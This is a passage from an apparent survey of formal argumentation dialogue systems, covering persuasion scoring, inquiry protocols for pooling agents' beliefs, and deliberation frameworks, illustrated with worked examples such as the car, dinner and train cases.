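The opening move and every attack then have a status, either *in* or *out*. A move is in if the other player has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is out. Otherwise it is out. A move that nobody has answered is therefore in, so the statuses can be worked out from the latest replies back to the opening. The proponent is the current winner if the opening move is in, and otherwise the opponent is. Every finite dialogue has exactly one assignment of statuses, but an endless chain of attacks would have two, one with all the odd-numbered moves in and one with all the even-numbered moves in.

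The table gives the shorter version of the car dialogue, renumbered, with P for Paul and O for Olga. It shows the statuses at two points.

| Move | Replies to | After P7 | After O8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: claim *safe* | nothing | in | out |
| O2: why *safe* | P1 | out | in |
| P3: *safe* since *airbag* | O2 | in | out |
| O4: concede *airbag* | P3 | (surrender) | (surrender) |
| O5: not-*safe* since *newspaper* | P3 | out | out |
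| P6: concede *newspaper* | O5 | (surrender) | (surrender) |
| P7: *so what* since *unreliable* | O5 | in | in |
| O8: not-*safe* since *fast* | P3 | (not yet made) | in |

After P7, nobody has answered Paul's point about newspapers, so P7 is in and O5, which it attacks, is out. O5 was the only attack on P3, so P3 is in. That puts O2 out and P1 in, so Paul is winning. Then Olga brings up the top speed. O8 is in because nobody has answered it, so P3 is out, which puts O2 in and P1 out. Olga is now winning, even though her newspaper argument is still out.

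In O4, Olga concedes a premise of P3, but a player surrenders to an argument only by conceding its conclusion. Without this refinement, admitting the obvious fact that the car has an airbag would have made P3 permanently "in", and Olga would have lost the game.

If Paul now retracts *safe*, he surrenders to the challenge O2. O2 then stays in regardless of later moves, and Paul may not reply to it with another reason for *safe*, so Olga's lead becomes permanent. In pure persuasion, she wins at this point. With a running score, she also wins if Paul leaves the dialogue after O8 without admitting anything.

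### Relevance

The running score also shows whether a move bears on the result. An attack is relevant if it changes the status of the opening move. A surrender is relevant if an attack at the same point would have changed that status. Prakken defines a stricter protocol in which every reply must be relevant and the player who is behind has the turn. Each turn then consists of any number of surrenders followed by at most one attack, since the attack puts the speaker ahead and ends the turn. Paul and Olga's eight moves fit this pattern, with O4 and O5 forming one turn and P6 and P7 the next.

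After O8, Paul could ask why Olga thinks the car is fast or give a new reason for calling it safe, since either would put him ahead. But he could not raise a second objection to the newspaper argument, O5, because it is already out and another attack would change nothing. If Olga later revived O5 by challenging P7, an attack on it could become relevant again.

The test depends only on the shape of the tree of replies, so Prakken admits that an argument such as "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round" might pass. He also defines a weaker form of relevance, under which an attack need only give the speaker a new way of winning or take one away from the other player. Olga could then give both of her arguments in one turn, and Paul would have to defeat both to regain the lead.

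Some ordinary tactics do not fit the framework because every reply has to name its target. Suppose a witness says that the suspect was at home with them on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether the day fell in the summer holiday, and only then points out that students are all away in the summer. The first two questions do not attack anything, and they might not work if the prosecutor had to say where they were leading.

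More seriously, the result can depend on when the dialogue stops. Under the strict protocol, the player who made the latest attack is always ahead. Prakken acknowledges in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue* that players can avoid losing simply by continuing to attack. In the car dialogue, Paul could question each premise Olga offers, then each premise she offers to support it, until she gives up. One remedy is to put some premises in the context, where nobody may challenge them. Another is to let a third party reverse the burden of proof, so that a player who challenges a premise has to argue against it.

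### What follows from the arguments exchanged

Prakken proves that the running score agrees with the logic under the conditions below: the proponent is the current winner exactly when the dialogue contains a justified argument for the topic. The players jointly build a structure of arguments and counterarguments. An argument in this structure is defended unless it has a premise that one player has challenged and the other has not supported, or a part that its speaker has retracted after a challenge. An argument is justified if it belongs to the grounded extension of the framework formed by all the arguments that can be built from the premises of the defended ones.

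The result holds for the permissive protocol and for both kinds of relevance, but only under these conditions:

- The dialogue is finite.
- It contains no surrenders, because a player can concede or retract without having to.
- It is logically completed. Roughly, the players have made every counterargument that the premises stated so far allow.
- An argument that defeats another still does so after either player adds support for its premises. This excludes logics that compare arguments by their weakest links, as in the work of the philosopher John Pollock.

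The car dialogue does not quite qualify, since it contains two concessions. We can leave those out and assume that both of Olga's arguments are stronger than the airbag argument, so that Paul cannot use it to attack them. After P7, the attacks form the same chain as in the example of Mary's phone bill, so the grounded extension contains the undercutter and the airbag argument. Paul's claim is justified, and he is ahead. After O8, the airbag argument has an attacker that nothing attacks. The grounded extension now contains the undercutter and the speed argument, and Olga is ahead.

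Logical completion is the most demanding condition. Suppose Paul had answered the newspaper reports by saying that a garage had disconnected his airbag, so it could not go off without cause. This would defeat Olga's argument but also his own, because a disconnected airbag does not make a car safe. The protocol allows Olga to point this out but cannot make her do so. If she fails to notice, P1 stays in and Paul is the current winner, although his own premises undermine his claim.

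Prakken therefore also asks what happens if the players continue and may use only arguments built from defended premises. If the proponent has a winning strategy in this endgame, the defended premises justify the topic. The converse also requires that no argument has infinitely many defeaters and that the set of defended arguments stays the same during the endgame. If that set could change, the opponent might use a defended premise to answer an old challenge and so revive a counterargument that had dropped out.

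Adding a sensible-looking rule can break the converse too. One example is a rule that players must keep their commitments consistent. Suppose the proponent supports a premise with *s* and, when the opponent challenges *s*, switches to another reason without retracting *s*. The opponent then attacks from not-*s*. The proponent's best answer is that the attack fails even if not-*s* is true, but this would commit him to not-*s*, which the rule forbids while he is committed to *s*. If the protocol also requires moves to be relevant, he cannot retract *s* either, because the challenge to it no longer affects the score. He therefore cannot win, even though the defended arguments justify his claim.

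### Arguments that nobody made

Logical completion only concerns what follows from premises that someone has stated, so it does not require players to say everything they know. Suppose Paul's car has a device that limits its speed, and Paul forgets to mention it. With the same adjustments as before, the dialogue after O8 still meets every condition of the theorem and Olga wins, although mentioning the device might have changed the result. Her win shows only that the arguments they exchanged do not justify the claim that the car is safe. A good argument for the claim may still exist, and Paul may even have had one.

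An opponent can also be ahead without establishing anything. Olga becomes the current winner with her first *why*, before she has said anything about the car. The logic favours the opponent too. In his work on adjudication, Prakken points out that the proponent in this kind of argument game loses when the evidence is balanced, and so carries the burden of persuasion for every claim. A defeat for *safe* may therefore mean only that the proponent failed to prove it.

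To win, the proponent needs an argument that survives the opponent's attacks, but its premises may still be false. The protocol's rules do not refer to the players' beliefs, so players can lie. Prakken gives an example in which the proponent takes the lead with an argument that uses a premise missing from his own belief base. The opponent can challenge that premise, but if she does not, it counts as defended whether or not it is true.

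Relating the outcome of a dialogue to what the agents believe requires assumptions about how they use their beliefs. Prakken reports two proofs about protocols that limit what agents may claim or accept according to their private information. Parsons and McBurney proved that, under one protocol, if both agents end up committed to the topic, it follows from their pooled beliefs. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud proved that, under another, agents can agree on a topic that does not follow from their pooled beliefs.

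## Inquiry protocols for conclusions no single agent could reach

Under some of the protocols in those proofs, agents can agree on a claim that their pooled beliefs do not support. In *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, Black and Hunter try to prevent this by specifying what each agent will say, as well as what it may say. Neither agent has a side to defend, because the purpose of an inquiry is to find out whether their combined information supports a claim. An agent that can build a good objection to the claim has to state it. The intended application is medicine, where people with different kinds of knowledge have to work together and a wrong result can harm a patient.

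### Ranked beliefs

A belief in this system is a fact, such as *a* or ¬*a* (not-*a*), or a rule, such as *a*→*b*, together with a number that is lower for stronger beliefs. For example, a rule from an established clinical guideline might get a lower number than one from a small trial. Each argument must be consistent and contain no unnecessary premises, and its strength is that of its weakest belief.

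One argument attacks another by contradicting its conclusion or one of its intermediate steps. The attack succeeds if the attacker is at least as strong as the part it contradicts. If the two are equally strong, only a strictly stronger argument can defeat the attacker. So if the best arguments for *c* and ¬*c* are equally strong, and nothing else defeats either of them, inquiries into *c* and ¬*c* both fail.

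Suppose two agents have these beliefs:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|
| *a* (3) | *a*→*b* (3) |
| *b*→*c* (3) | *d* (2) |
| *e* (1) | *d*→¬*b* (2) |
| *e*→¬*d* (1) | |

Neither agent can argue for *c* on its own. Agent 1 cannot get from *a* to *b*, and agent 2 has neither *a* nor the rule that leads to *c*.

### Building an argument and testing it

The agents take turns and have three locutions: open, assert and close. When an agent asserts an argument, it adds all the argument's premises to its commitment store, and the other agent can then use those premises in its own arguments. Agents cannot retract assertions, so the stores only grow. An inquiry ends when both agents close it in consecutive turns, because an agent that has nothing to add may have something to add once the other has spoken.

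In an argument inquiry, agents look for the parts of an argument. The topic is a rule, and opening the inquiry creates a query store that contains the rule's premises and conclusion. For *b*→*c*, the query store is {*b*, *c*}. During the inquiry, an agent may assert an argument for anything in the store, or open a nested inquiry into another rule whose conclusion is in the store. The agents thus work backwards from the claim to the facts.

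In a warrant inquiry, two agents determine whether an argument for a claim is undefeated. The claim is the topic, and the first argument that either agent asserts for it becomes the root of a tree. The children of each argument are the arguments that defeat it. As with Prakken's running score, an argument is undefeated if all its children are defeated. Once there is a root, an agent may assert an argument only if that changes the tree. An agent may also open an argument inquiry into a rule whose conclusion contradicts something that follows from the stores, so the agents can also build counterarguments together. The outcome is the root argument if it is undefeated, and otherwise nothing.

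These rules usually leave an agent with several legal moves. Earlier work by Parsons and colleagues narrowed the choice with attitudes that limit what an agent may assert, but Black and Hunter go further and give a strategy that always picks exactly one:

1. If the agent can build a legal argument from its own beliefs and the other agent's store, it asserts one.
2. Otherwise, if it holds a rule that it may legally open an inquiry into, it opens one.
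3. Otherwise, it closes the current inquiry.

If there are several candidates of the same kind, an arbitrary numbering of the beliefs breaks the tie. With the beliefs above, the strategy produces this dialogue:

| Move | Agent | Utterance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | open a warrant inquiry into *c* | |
| 2 | 2 | close | none, because agent 1 still has a move |
| 3 | 1 | open an argument inquiry into *b*→*c* | query store {*b*, *c*} |
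| 4 | 2 | open an argument inquiry into *a*→*b* | query store {*a*, *b*} |
| 5 | 1 | assert *a* | agent 2 can now use *a* |
| 6 | 2 | assert *b*, from *a* and *a*→*b* | agent 1 can now use *a*→*b* |
| 7, 8 | 1, 2 | close, close | ends the inquiry into *a*→*b* |
| 9 | 1 | assert *c*, from *a*, *a*→*b* and *b*→*c* | root argument, undefeated |
| 10, 11 | 2, 1 | close, close | ends the inquiry into *b*→*c* |
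| 12 | 2 | assert ¬*b*, from *d* and *d*→¬*b* | root argument defeated |
| 13 | 1 | assert ¬*d*, from *e* and *e*→¬*d* | root argument undefeated again |

The argument for *c* depends on *b*, and the argument for *b* has strength 3. Agent 2's argument for ¬*b* has strength 2 and defeats it, since lower numbers mean stronger arguments. But the argument for ¬*b* depends on *d*, which has strength 2, and agent 1 has an argument for ¬*d* with strength 1. Agent 2 cannot use *d* to defeat that argument because *d* is weaker. The agents look for further arguments for ¬*b* and ¬*d*, find none that changes the tree, and close the dialogue. The outcome is the argument for *c*.

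Agent 2 supplied both the missing link in the argument and the objection to it. In a persuasion dialogue, an agent that wanted to establish *c* would have had no reason to mention *d*.

### Why the result matches the pooled beliefs

Prakken's theorem about his persuasion framework compared the winner with the arguments that the players had put forward. Black and Hunter use a more demanding benchmark, which is what a single agent would conclude if it had both belief bases. They state two results for dialogues in which both agents follow the strategy:

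- An argument inquiry is sound and complete. When it ends, its outcome contains exactly those arguments for members of the query store that one can build from the pooled beliefs.
- A warrant inquiry is sound and complete for its root argument. It returns that argument exactly when the argument is undefeated in the tree built from the pooled beliefs.

Every such dialogue also ends, because the belief bases are finite and nobody may repeat an assertion or reopen an inquiry.

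One half of the proof shows that any argument the agents find can also be built from their pooled beliefs. Agents assert only what they can build from their own beliefs and the other agent's store, so everything in the stores comes from one of the belief bases.

The other half relies on an agent closing only when it has nothing left to assert or open. The reasoning is easiest to follow when no chain of rules leads back to its own starting point. Suppose the pool contains an argument for *c*. One of the agents has the last rule in that argument, so it will open an inquiry into the rule, which puts the rule's premises into the query store. If a premise is a fact, whoever believes it will assert it. If it follows from another rule, whoever has that rule will open a further inquiry, and so on until the agents reach facts. The same search finds the counterarguments, since each of them contradicts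 something already in the stores. The agents therefore build the same tree that one would get from the pool.

The soundness of a warrant inquiry depends on the agents finding every objection that their pooled beliefs support. If they miss one, they might return an argument that those beliefs defeat.

Because the outcome depends on the root argument alone, an empty outcome shows only that the agents' first argument failed. In a variant of the example, agent 1 believes *f* (1) instead of *e*, and agent 2 also has the rule *f*→*c* (1). The pool now contains two arguments for *c*. The one from *a* is defeated, because nothing counters ¬*b* any more, and the one from *f* is undefeated. If agent 2 opens the dialogue and agent 1 opens an inquiry into *b*→*c*, agent 2 can then inquire into *a*→*b* or *f*→*c*, and the choice depends on the arbitrary numbering. If it picks *f*→*c*, the argument from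 *f* becomes the root and the inquiry succeeds. If it picks *a*→*b*, the argument from *a* becomes the root and the outcome is empty, even though the undefeated argument for *c* is in the stores by the end.

The theorems also depend on cooperation that nobody can check. An observer can verify that each move is legal, because the protocol refers only to public information, but not that an agent is following the strategy, which refers to private beliefs. If agent 1 had kept quiet about *e* in the original example, the dialogue would still have looked proper, and the argument for *c* would have stayed defeated. Black and Hunter note that their warrant inquiries look very similar to the dialogues in Prakken's persuasion framework but differ in how agents choose among the legal moves.

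### Why not simply pool everything

Agents that want to reach the conclusions that follow from their pooled beliefs could exchange their belief bases and let one agent do the reasoning. Black and Hunter accept that this is sometimes the better choice, but they note that privacy rules may forbid it, especially in medicine, and that the belief bases may be so large that sending them would be impractical. An inquiry is instead a directed search that reveals only what could bear on the topic.

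In their medical example, a surgeon's agent is trying to determine whether a patient with breast pain should have a mammogram, and the patient's agent has her records. The surgeon's agent has a rule that non-cyclical pain calls for a mammogram and a stronger rule that pregnancy counts against one. It opens an inquiry into each rule. The patient's agent reveals that her pain is non-cyclical and then that she is pregnant, but keeps the rest of her records private. The argument against the mammogram prevails because it uses the stronger rule. These rules are illustrative and are not medical advice.

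The protection is limited because the agents have to reveal anything relevant, however sensitive. In the example with *c*, they disclose all seven of their beliefs, so pooling would have been quicker and no less private. Inquiry is worthwhile when most of what the agents know is irrelevant to the question. Black's doctoral thesis presents another strategy that builds only a pruned version of the tree and is still sound and complete.

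The agents' pooled beliefs are also not always the right standard for judging the outcome of an inquiry. Black and Hunter give the example of a medical student discussing a diagnosis with a consultant, where the best result might be the one the consultant would reach without using any of the student's beliefs.

### Other ways to find joint arguments

Several earlier inquiry protocols could not guarantee that agents would find an argument whose parts were split between them. Amgoud, Maudet, Parsons and Wooldridge proposed one under which a dialogue can fail even though the agents' pooled beliefs contain an argument for the topic. McBurney and Parsons designed another for scientific questions, such as whether a new chemical causes cancer. It has more than thirty types of move, but participants exchange only arguments that one of them can build alone, so with the beliefs in our example they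 would never reach an argument for *c*. Another group proved soundness and completeness for a system based on the same logic as Black and Hunter's, but had to assume that a single agent could build each argument.

In *Agent Strategies for ABA-based Information-seeking and Inquiry Dialogues*, Fan and Toni have agents contribute parts of arguments instead of whole arguments. They use assumption-based argumentation, in which an argument derives a claim from assumptions using rules, and another argument attacks it by deriving the contrary of one of those assumptions. An agent can utter a single rule, assumption or contrary, and each utterance must relate to an earlier one. The strategy requires agents to be truthful, uttering only what is in their own belief bases, and thorough, never passing while they have something truthful and legal to say. If both agents follow it, the claim is acceptable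 given what they have said exactly when it is acceptable given everything they know. This holds for grounded semantics and two others.

Their example comes from the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a jury has to decide whether a boy is guilty of murder. Two jurors assume that nobody has proved his guilt, and this assumption fails if either of two witnesses is believable. Juror 8 knows that the second witness contradicts the first and that poor eyesight would make the second unbelievable. Juror 9 knows that the second witness has poor eyesight. Together, they can dismiss both witnesses. Juror 9 also knows that one witness is blonde and the other is poor, but neither fact comes up because neither is relevant.

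It is odd that the jurors dismiss the first witness because the second contradicts the first, and then dismiss the second as unreliable. Their rules permit this because they treat the contradiction as a plain fact. The dialogue correctly produces what follows from those rules, so a proof of soundness does not protect against a bad rule that the agents already had.

Fan and Toni also study focused dialogues, which explore only one way of proving or defending the claim and so reveal less. If such a dialogue succeeds, the claim is acceptable given everything the agents know, but if it fails, the claim may still be acceptable. For instance, agents might try to derive a claim from *a*, find no support for *a*, and stop, although the claim also follows from *b*, which one of them knows to be true. Agents who care a lot about privacy could start with a focused dialogue and move on to a thorough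 one only if it fails.

Some soundness results do not require honest agents. In *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, Fan and Toni (2014) allow agents to make up rules. They prove that if a dialogue succeeds, its claim is acceptable relative to what the agents have said. Like Prakken's theorem, this result does not link the claim's acceptability to anything the agents believe.

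### When agents may stop asking

Larger groups need to know when they can safely drop a question. In *Tractable Inquiry in Information-Rich Environments*, Dunin-Kęplicz and Strachocka study inquiries among any number of agents, where a claim can be true, false, unknown or inconsistent, meaning that some sources support it and others support its negation. The agents broadcast facts and rules, and a shared query store tracks the open questions.

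Under the narrow-minded strategy, the group drops a question as soon as it has any answer other than "unknown". This strategy is neither sound nor complete, as the following case shows. Three agents are deciding whether to enter a building where a suspect may be holding a hostage. One rule lets them presume that the suspect is inside unless surveillance shows otherwise, so they have an answer and drop the question. Then a surveillance report indicates that the suspect is not there, and the presumption lapses. The agents also know that the suspect is armed and that someone has heard shots from the building, which would be enough to conclude that the suspect is inside. But nobody puts this evidence together, because the question is no longer open. The inquiry ends with "unknown", even though the pooled information supports entering the building.

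The open-minded strategy, which never drops a question, is sound and complete. If *n* agents need *M* facts and rules to settle the topic, they exchange at most (*n* + 2)*M* messages, and computing the final answer takes polynomial time. The narrow-minded strategy needs the same order of messages in the worst case, and more computation because the group updates its answers after every assertion. Stopping early may still save messages in ordinary cases, but the agents cannot tell from an answer whether later evidence will overturn it, since their logic is nonmonotonic.

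### Convergence on the truth

All these completeness results assume that beliefs stay fixed during the dialogue. The agents converge on what their initial information supports, and if they share a false belief, the protocol will not expose it. Real inquiries, especially scientific ones, go on for years while new evidence comes in.

McBurney and Parsons designed their protocol for scientific questions with this kind of inquiry in mind. They studied how the state of a debate at one moment relates to the position it reaches in the long run, and proved a result that they compare to statistical hypothesis testing. The comparison is apt because the state of a debate at one moment, like a sample, can mislead. Participants may not yet have stated all their arguments, or important evidence may turn up later. We can identify even the long-run position with the truth only if we also assume that the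 evidence eventually favours the truth and that somebody in the debate notices.

### Arguments with unstated premises

The systems described so far require agents to state every premise, which people rarely do. An argument that leaves out some premises is called an enthymeme. *Using Enthymemes in an Inquiry Dialogue System* (Black and Hunter, 2008) gives the example of a man who tells his wife that she needs an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain. He leaves out the rule that people need umbrellas when it rains because he expects her to know it.

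Each agent in the system has its own beliefs and an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how far it can treat each statement as common knowledge with the other agent. The speaker may leave out premises whose estimate is at least 0.5. The hearer tries to complete the argument from what it regards as common knowledge. It agrees if it succeeds; otherwise it makes a *quiz* move, and the speaker repeats the argument with one more premise. In the worst case, this continues until the speaker has given the whole argument. Afterwards both agents revise their estimates, which changes how much they can leave out next time.

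This system is complete in the sense that if the pooled beliefs contain an argument for the topic, the dialogue ends with one agent agreeing to an argument for it. But agreement means only that the hearer found some way to complete the argument. Suppose the husband thinks his wife needs an umbrella because anyone who walks to work when rain is forecast needs one. He mentions the forecast and her walk, but not the rule. She may complete the argument with a simpler rule, that anyone needs an umbrella when rain is forecast. They agree for different reasons, and would disagree if rain were forecast on a day when she takes the car. The system also builds arguments without testing them against counterarguments.

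Misunderstandings do more damage when people attack each other's arguments. *A Sound and Complete Dialogue System for Handling Misunderstandings* (Xydis, Hampson and colleagues, 2022) describes a conversation in which Alice says she can eat at a restaurant because she has found a job. Bob replies that she can't afford it, since she owes money, and Alice answers that she has made a deal with her creditors. Bob meant money she has to repay Kate today, but Alice thought he meant her bills, so her reply does not affect his argument. She still seems to have won, because she has answered his objection and he has not countered her reply.

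To sort this out, their system has locutions that let Bob ask Alice what she intends by her reply and what she assumed he meant, and then confirm or correct her assumption. Xydis and colleagues state that if the participants are honest and make every available move, the status of each move matches the status of the full argument behind it. They give an example but no proof. The restaurant case shows a weakness in any score based on who has replied to whom, because a player can be ahead after making a reply that misses its target and answers nothing.

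### An inquiry game for medical experts

The systems above start from logic, but Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025), in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, start from what doctors need when discussing a case. They reviewed fourteen articles on communication among medical experts, mostly about conferences where specialists discuss cancer patients, and drew up fourteen requirements. Twelve of the articles mention that experts should be able to share knowledge, and eleven mention detailed and open discussion. Other requirements concern equal participation and a way to resolve disagreements, which matter because a junior doctor may hesitate to contradict a senior one.

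In the resulting game, two or more experts, who may be people or software, can ask three kinds of question instead of simply requesting a reason. An expert can ask for an explanation of something they accept but do not understand, a justification of something they do not accept, or a clarification of a term. Hamblin's *why* and the moves derived from it do not separate requests for explanation from requests for justification, although the two call for different answers. A record of these exchanges can later help explain the recommendation to the patient or the doctor in charge.

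In the running example, a psychologist, a general practitioner and an endocrinologist discuss a 48-year-old woman with fatigue, weight gain and dry skin. The psychologist suspects depression, but the endocrinologist suspects an underactive thyroid, citing the dry skin and a family history of autoimmune disease. The psychologist comes to agree, and they discuss which blood tests to order. When the others want to finish, the psychologist refuses to close the inquiry until they have considered one more test, then agrees to close after the endocrinologist explains why it isn't needed yet. As in Black and Hunter's system, no participant can end the inquiry while another still has something to raise.

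Shaheen and colleagues built a prototype web application and report that a small formative study confirmed that the game meets the experts' needs. This is evidence that doctors could work with such a protocol, but not that their diagnoses would be more accurate. Showing that would require comparing the game's recommendations with those of an ordinary case conference. The example also fits the definition of an inquiry only loosely, because choosing tests is a matter of deliberation and depends on costs, risks and priorities as well as evidence.

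## Deliberation protocols for deciding together what to do

Once the medical experts had agreed on a likely diagnosis, they still had to decide which blood tests to order. People can agree on what a test costs and what it might reveal, and still disagree about whether it is worth doing. A deliberating group therefore has to settle which considerations count and which option does best on them.

### The same dinner decided in two ways

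Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton (2013), in *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues*, compare two conversations in which the same three people look for somewhere to eat during a conference. The options are the Thai Palace, an Italian restaurant called La Zingara and a fast-food place called Nosh. Each person has a private rule for what makes a restaurant acceptable. Harry wants Thai food, George wants good food at the lowest price, and Jane wants food that is good and healthy.

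In the persuasion dialogue, Harry proposes the Thai Palace and has to persuade the others. George objects that it is far away, but his concern turns out to be the cost of a taxi. A meal at the Thai Palace costs $15 and the taxi $10, the same total as a $25 meal at La Zingara, so George accepts that the Thai Palace is no more expensive. Jane accepts once Harry points out that Thai food contains a lot of vegetables. Harry never has to show that the Thai Palace is better than La Zingara, which meets George's and Jane's conditions equally well.

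In the deliberation, they have the same tastes but nobody is committed to a restaurant. They mention options and features, and a feature becomes a shared criterion when one person suggests it and another endorses it. Their final criteria are good food, atmosphere, wine and no taxi ride, and they choose La Zingara. Harry suggests that the cuisine matters, but nobody endorses this, so it does not become a criterion. Wine and atmosphere do, although neither was in anyone's private rule.

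So the same people, with the same facts and tastes, go to different restaurants. Harry's success in the persuasion dialogue shows that everyone finds the Thai Palace acceptable, but not that it is the best choice for the group. The result of the deliberation depends on which criteria one person happens to mention and another supports.

Many of the utterances are the same in both conversations, but they serve different purposes. When Jane says that the food at La Zingara is good, in the persuasion dialogue she is telling Harry what his restaurant has to match. In the deliberation, she is suggesting that the group should care about quality. An observer may be unable to tell the two types apart, and the participants may disagree about which one they are in.

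### Where the line falls

Researchers have distinguished persuasion from deliberation in several ways. Walton once seemed to think that persuasion could not be about actions, but by 2006 he classified a dispute about whether tipping is a good policy as persuasion. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton hold that persuasion can be about either facts or actions, and that it differs from deliberation in whose preferences count. A person being persuaded may judge a proposal entirely by their own preferences, while a deliberating group has to construct shared ones. Participants in a deliberation have no burden of proof because they don't start with a position to defend. The distinction also depends on whether the participants can carry out the action they are discussing. People who debate online whether colleges should ban fraternities are engaged in persuasion, since they cannot impose a ban themselves.

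An earlier account by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Computational Representation of Persuasive Argument*, classifies a dialogue by what the participants want at the outset. If one wants an action done and the other wants it not done, they disagree, which may call for persuasion. If only one of them has a view, the other can ask for a plan. They deliberate only if neither has a view. The dinner conversation would not be a deliberation by this test, because all three people start with a favourite. The 2013 criterion is more useful because people rarely begin a joint decision without preferences, and the important difference is whether they insist on them.

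Walton, Toniolo and Norman, in *Dialectical Models of Deliberation, Problem Solving and Decision Making*, add that the options can change during a deliberation. Asking "Where should we eat?" leaves room for new answers, whereas "Let's eat at Gino's" fixes the proposal. In their example, a couple is choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream when the shop owner brings out a tub of cherry. They note that many computer models of deliberation were adapted from persuasion models and have inherited some of their features.

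### The eight stages

In *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*, McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons (2007) present what they describe as the first formal framework for deliberation, which they had outlined in 2001. The participants discuss actions, goals, facts, constraints on what they can do, perspectives from which to judge an action (such as its cost), and evaluations of actions from those perspectives. The table shows the dinner conversation, slightly rearranged, divided into the eight stages.

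| Stage | What the participants do | The dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Raise the governing question | Jane asks where they should eat |
| Inform | Discuss goals, constraints and relevant facts | They want good food, and nobody has a car |
| Propose | Suggest possible actions | Harry suggests the Thai Palace, George suggests Nosh and Jane suggests La Zingara |
| Consider | Comment on the proposals, for and against | Nosh has no wine, and the Thai Palace would mean a taxi |
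| Revise | Change goals, proposals or facts | They add wine and atmosphere to their goals and drop Nosh |
| Recommend | Put one action forward for acceptance or rejection | Harry recommends La Zingara because it is closer |
| Confirm | All confirm that they accept it | All three agree to La Zingara |
| Close | End the dialogue | They leave for dinner |

The main locutions include *propose*, which puts something up for discussion, and *assert*, which commits the speaker to it. *Prefer* ranks one option above another, and *ask_justify* requests a reason for an assertion. *Move* calls for a decision on an action, and the others respond by asserting or rejecting it. Participants can also retract an earlier utterance or withdraw from the dialogue. Because a proposal is not a commitment, Harry can *propose* the Thai Palace and later *move* that the group go to La Zingara without contradicting himself.

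The order of the stages is fairly loose. Open comes first and happens only once, and Close comes last. Participants must go through Inform before any of the middle stages. They cannot consider proposals before making any, revise before considering, or confirm before recommending. Otherwise they can return to a stage as often as they need. Only Open and Close have to occur in every dialogue that ends normally, so a group can stop without deciding anything.

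The framework has been very influential, but Walton, Toniolo and Norman argue in *Towards a Richer Model of Deliberation Dialogue* that it handles new information badly. Participants can add facts to their commitment stores only during the Inform stage. In one of their examples, Brian follows the instructions for removing a black line from his scans, but the line remains. If a software agent acting for Brian could not record this failure, it would keep proposing the same instructions. The problem is less serious than the example suggests, because the group could return to the Inform stage, but doing so for every new fact would be clumsy. Walton and colleagues propose an extra locution, *disclose*, for sharing new facts while discussing proposals.

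Walton and colleagues also ask when a group should stop. If the participants never agree on an action, the eight-stage framework seems to count the deliberation as a failure, even if it has exposed serious flaws in some of the proposals. They suggest ten criteria for success, including whether the participants overlooked a proposal, how accurate their information was and how thoroughly they tested each option. Several of these are hard for participants to apply during the dialogue, since a group that has overlooked a good option will usually not know it.

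### Who may cancel an agreement

Circumstances can also change after participants have agreed on an action. *Retraction and Revocation in Agent Deliberation Dialogs* (McBurney and Parsons, 2007) describes why rules for retraction are hard to design. If participants can retract anything at any time, malicious, whimsical or faulty agents can wreck the dialogue or delay a decision. But rational agents may see no point in taking part if retraction is banned, because nobody can admit to a change of mind.

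Their solution is for each proposal to specify who will carry out the action and who may cancel it once it has been accepted. This also distinguishes several familiar speech acts. Suppose Harry is speaking to Jane about booking a table:

| What Harry makes | Who would book | Who may cancel |
|---|---|---|
| A proposal | Harry | Harry or Jane |
| A promise | Harry | Jane |
| An entreaty | Jane | Jane |
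| A command | Jane | Harry |

Once Jane accepts Harry's promise to book a table, only she can release him from it, whereas only Harry can withdraw a command that she book the table. McBurney and Parsons acknowledge that these conventions vary. Harry might, for example, be able to take back an entreaty after Jane has agreed to it, though his reputation would suffer somewhat.

The right to cancel is of limited use because, under their rules, a dialogue that requires unanimous agreement ends as soon as everyone has accepted the proposal. With two participants, neither can cancel once Jane has accepted. In a larger group, someone can cancel after some members have accepted, but only until everyone has. To allow cancellation when circumstances change after the decision, a designer would have to keep the dialogue open until somebody has carried out the action.

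### Arguing for an action

The eight stages organise a discussion of proposals but do not specify what makes a good argument for a proposal. Atkinson and colleagues begin with a textbook inference. Someone has to be in London at 4.15, and the 2.30 train would get them there on time, so they decide to catch it. A person can accept both premises and still reasonably refuse to take it, because there may be another way to get there, something better to do with the afternoon, or a side effect that makes the trip a bad idea.

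They therefore treat such an argument as a presumption in favour of the action, which stands until someone raises an objection that the speaker cannot answer. The full argument has five elements: in circumstances R, we should do A, to reach new circumstances S, which will achieve goal G, which will promote value V. In their example, someone in Liverpool has a friend who is about to leave London for Australia:

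- R: The friend is still in London, and the 2.30 train arrives there at 4.15.
- A: Catch the 2.30 train.
- S: Be in London before 4.30.
- G: See the friend before he leaves.
- V: Friendship.

Separating S, G and V matters because each allows different alternatives. The traveller could reach London (S) by car. Driving to Heathrow and meeting the friend at the airport might be enough to see him (G), and a phone call and an apology might be enough to maintain the friendship (V).

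Atkinson and colleagues list sixteen questions that a critic can ask, which we can group by what they target:

| Target | Critical questions |
|---|---|
| Circumstances R | Are they possible? Are they true? |
| Action A | Is it possible? |
| New circumstances S | Are they possible? Would A bring them about? Could something else? |
| Goal G | Is it possible? Would A achieve it? Could something else? |
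| Value V | Does G promote it? Is it a legitimate value? Could something else promote it? Does A have a side effect that harms it? |
| Other values | Does A promote another value? Does A have a side effect that harms one? Does A rule out an action that would promote one? |

Suppose three people object to the plan to catch the train. One says that engineering works have delayed its arrival until 5.00. Another says that a phone call would do just as much for the friendship. The third says that going would break the traveller's promise to help a colleague this afternoon.

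Checking a timetable can settle the objection about the delay. Whether a phone call would achieve as much depends on what the friend cares about, which the traveller may know best. But two people could agree on every fact about the promise and still disagree about whether it matters more than saying goodbye. Atkinson and colleagues quote the philosopher John Searle's view that perfectly rational agents with perfect information can disagree in this way because their values and interests differ. An argument for an action can therefore persuade only one of two listeners even though neither has made a mistake.

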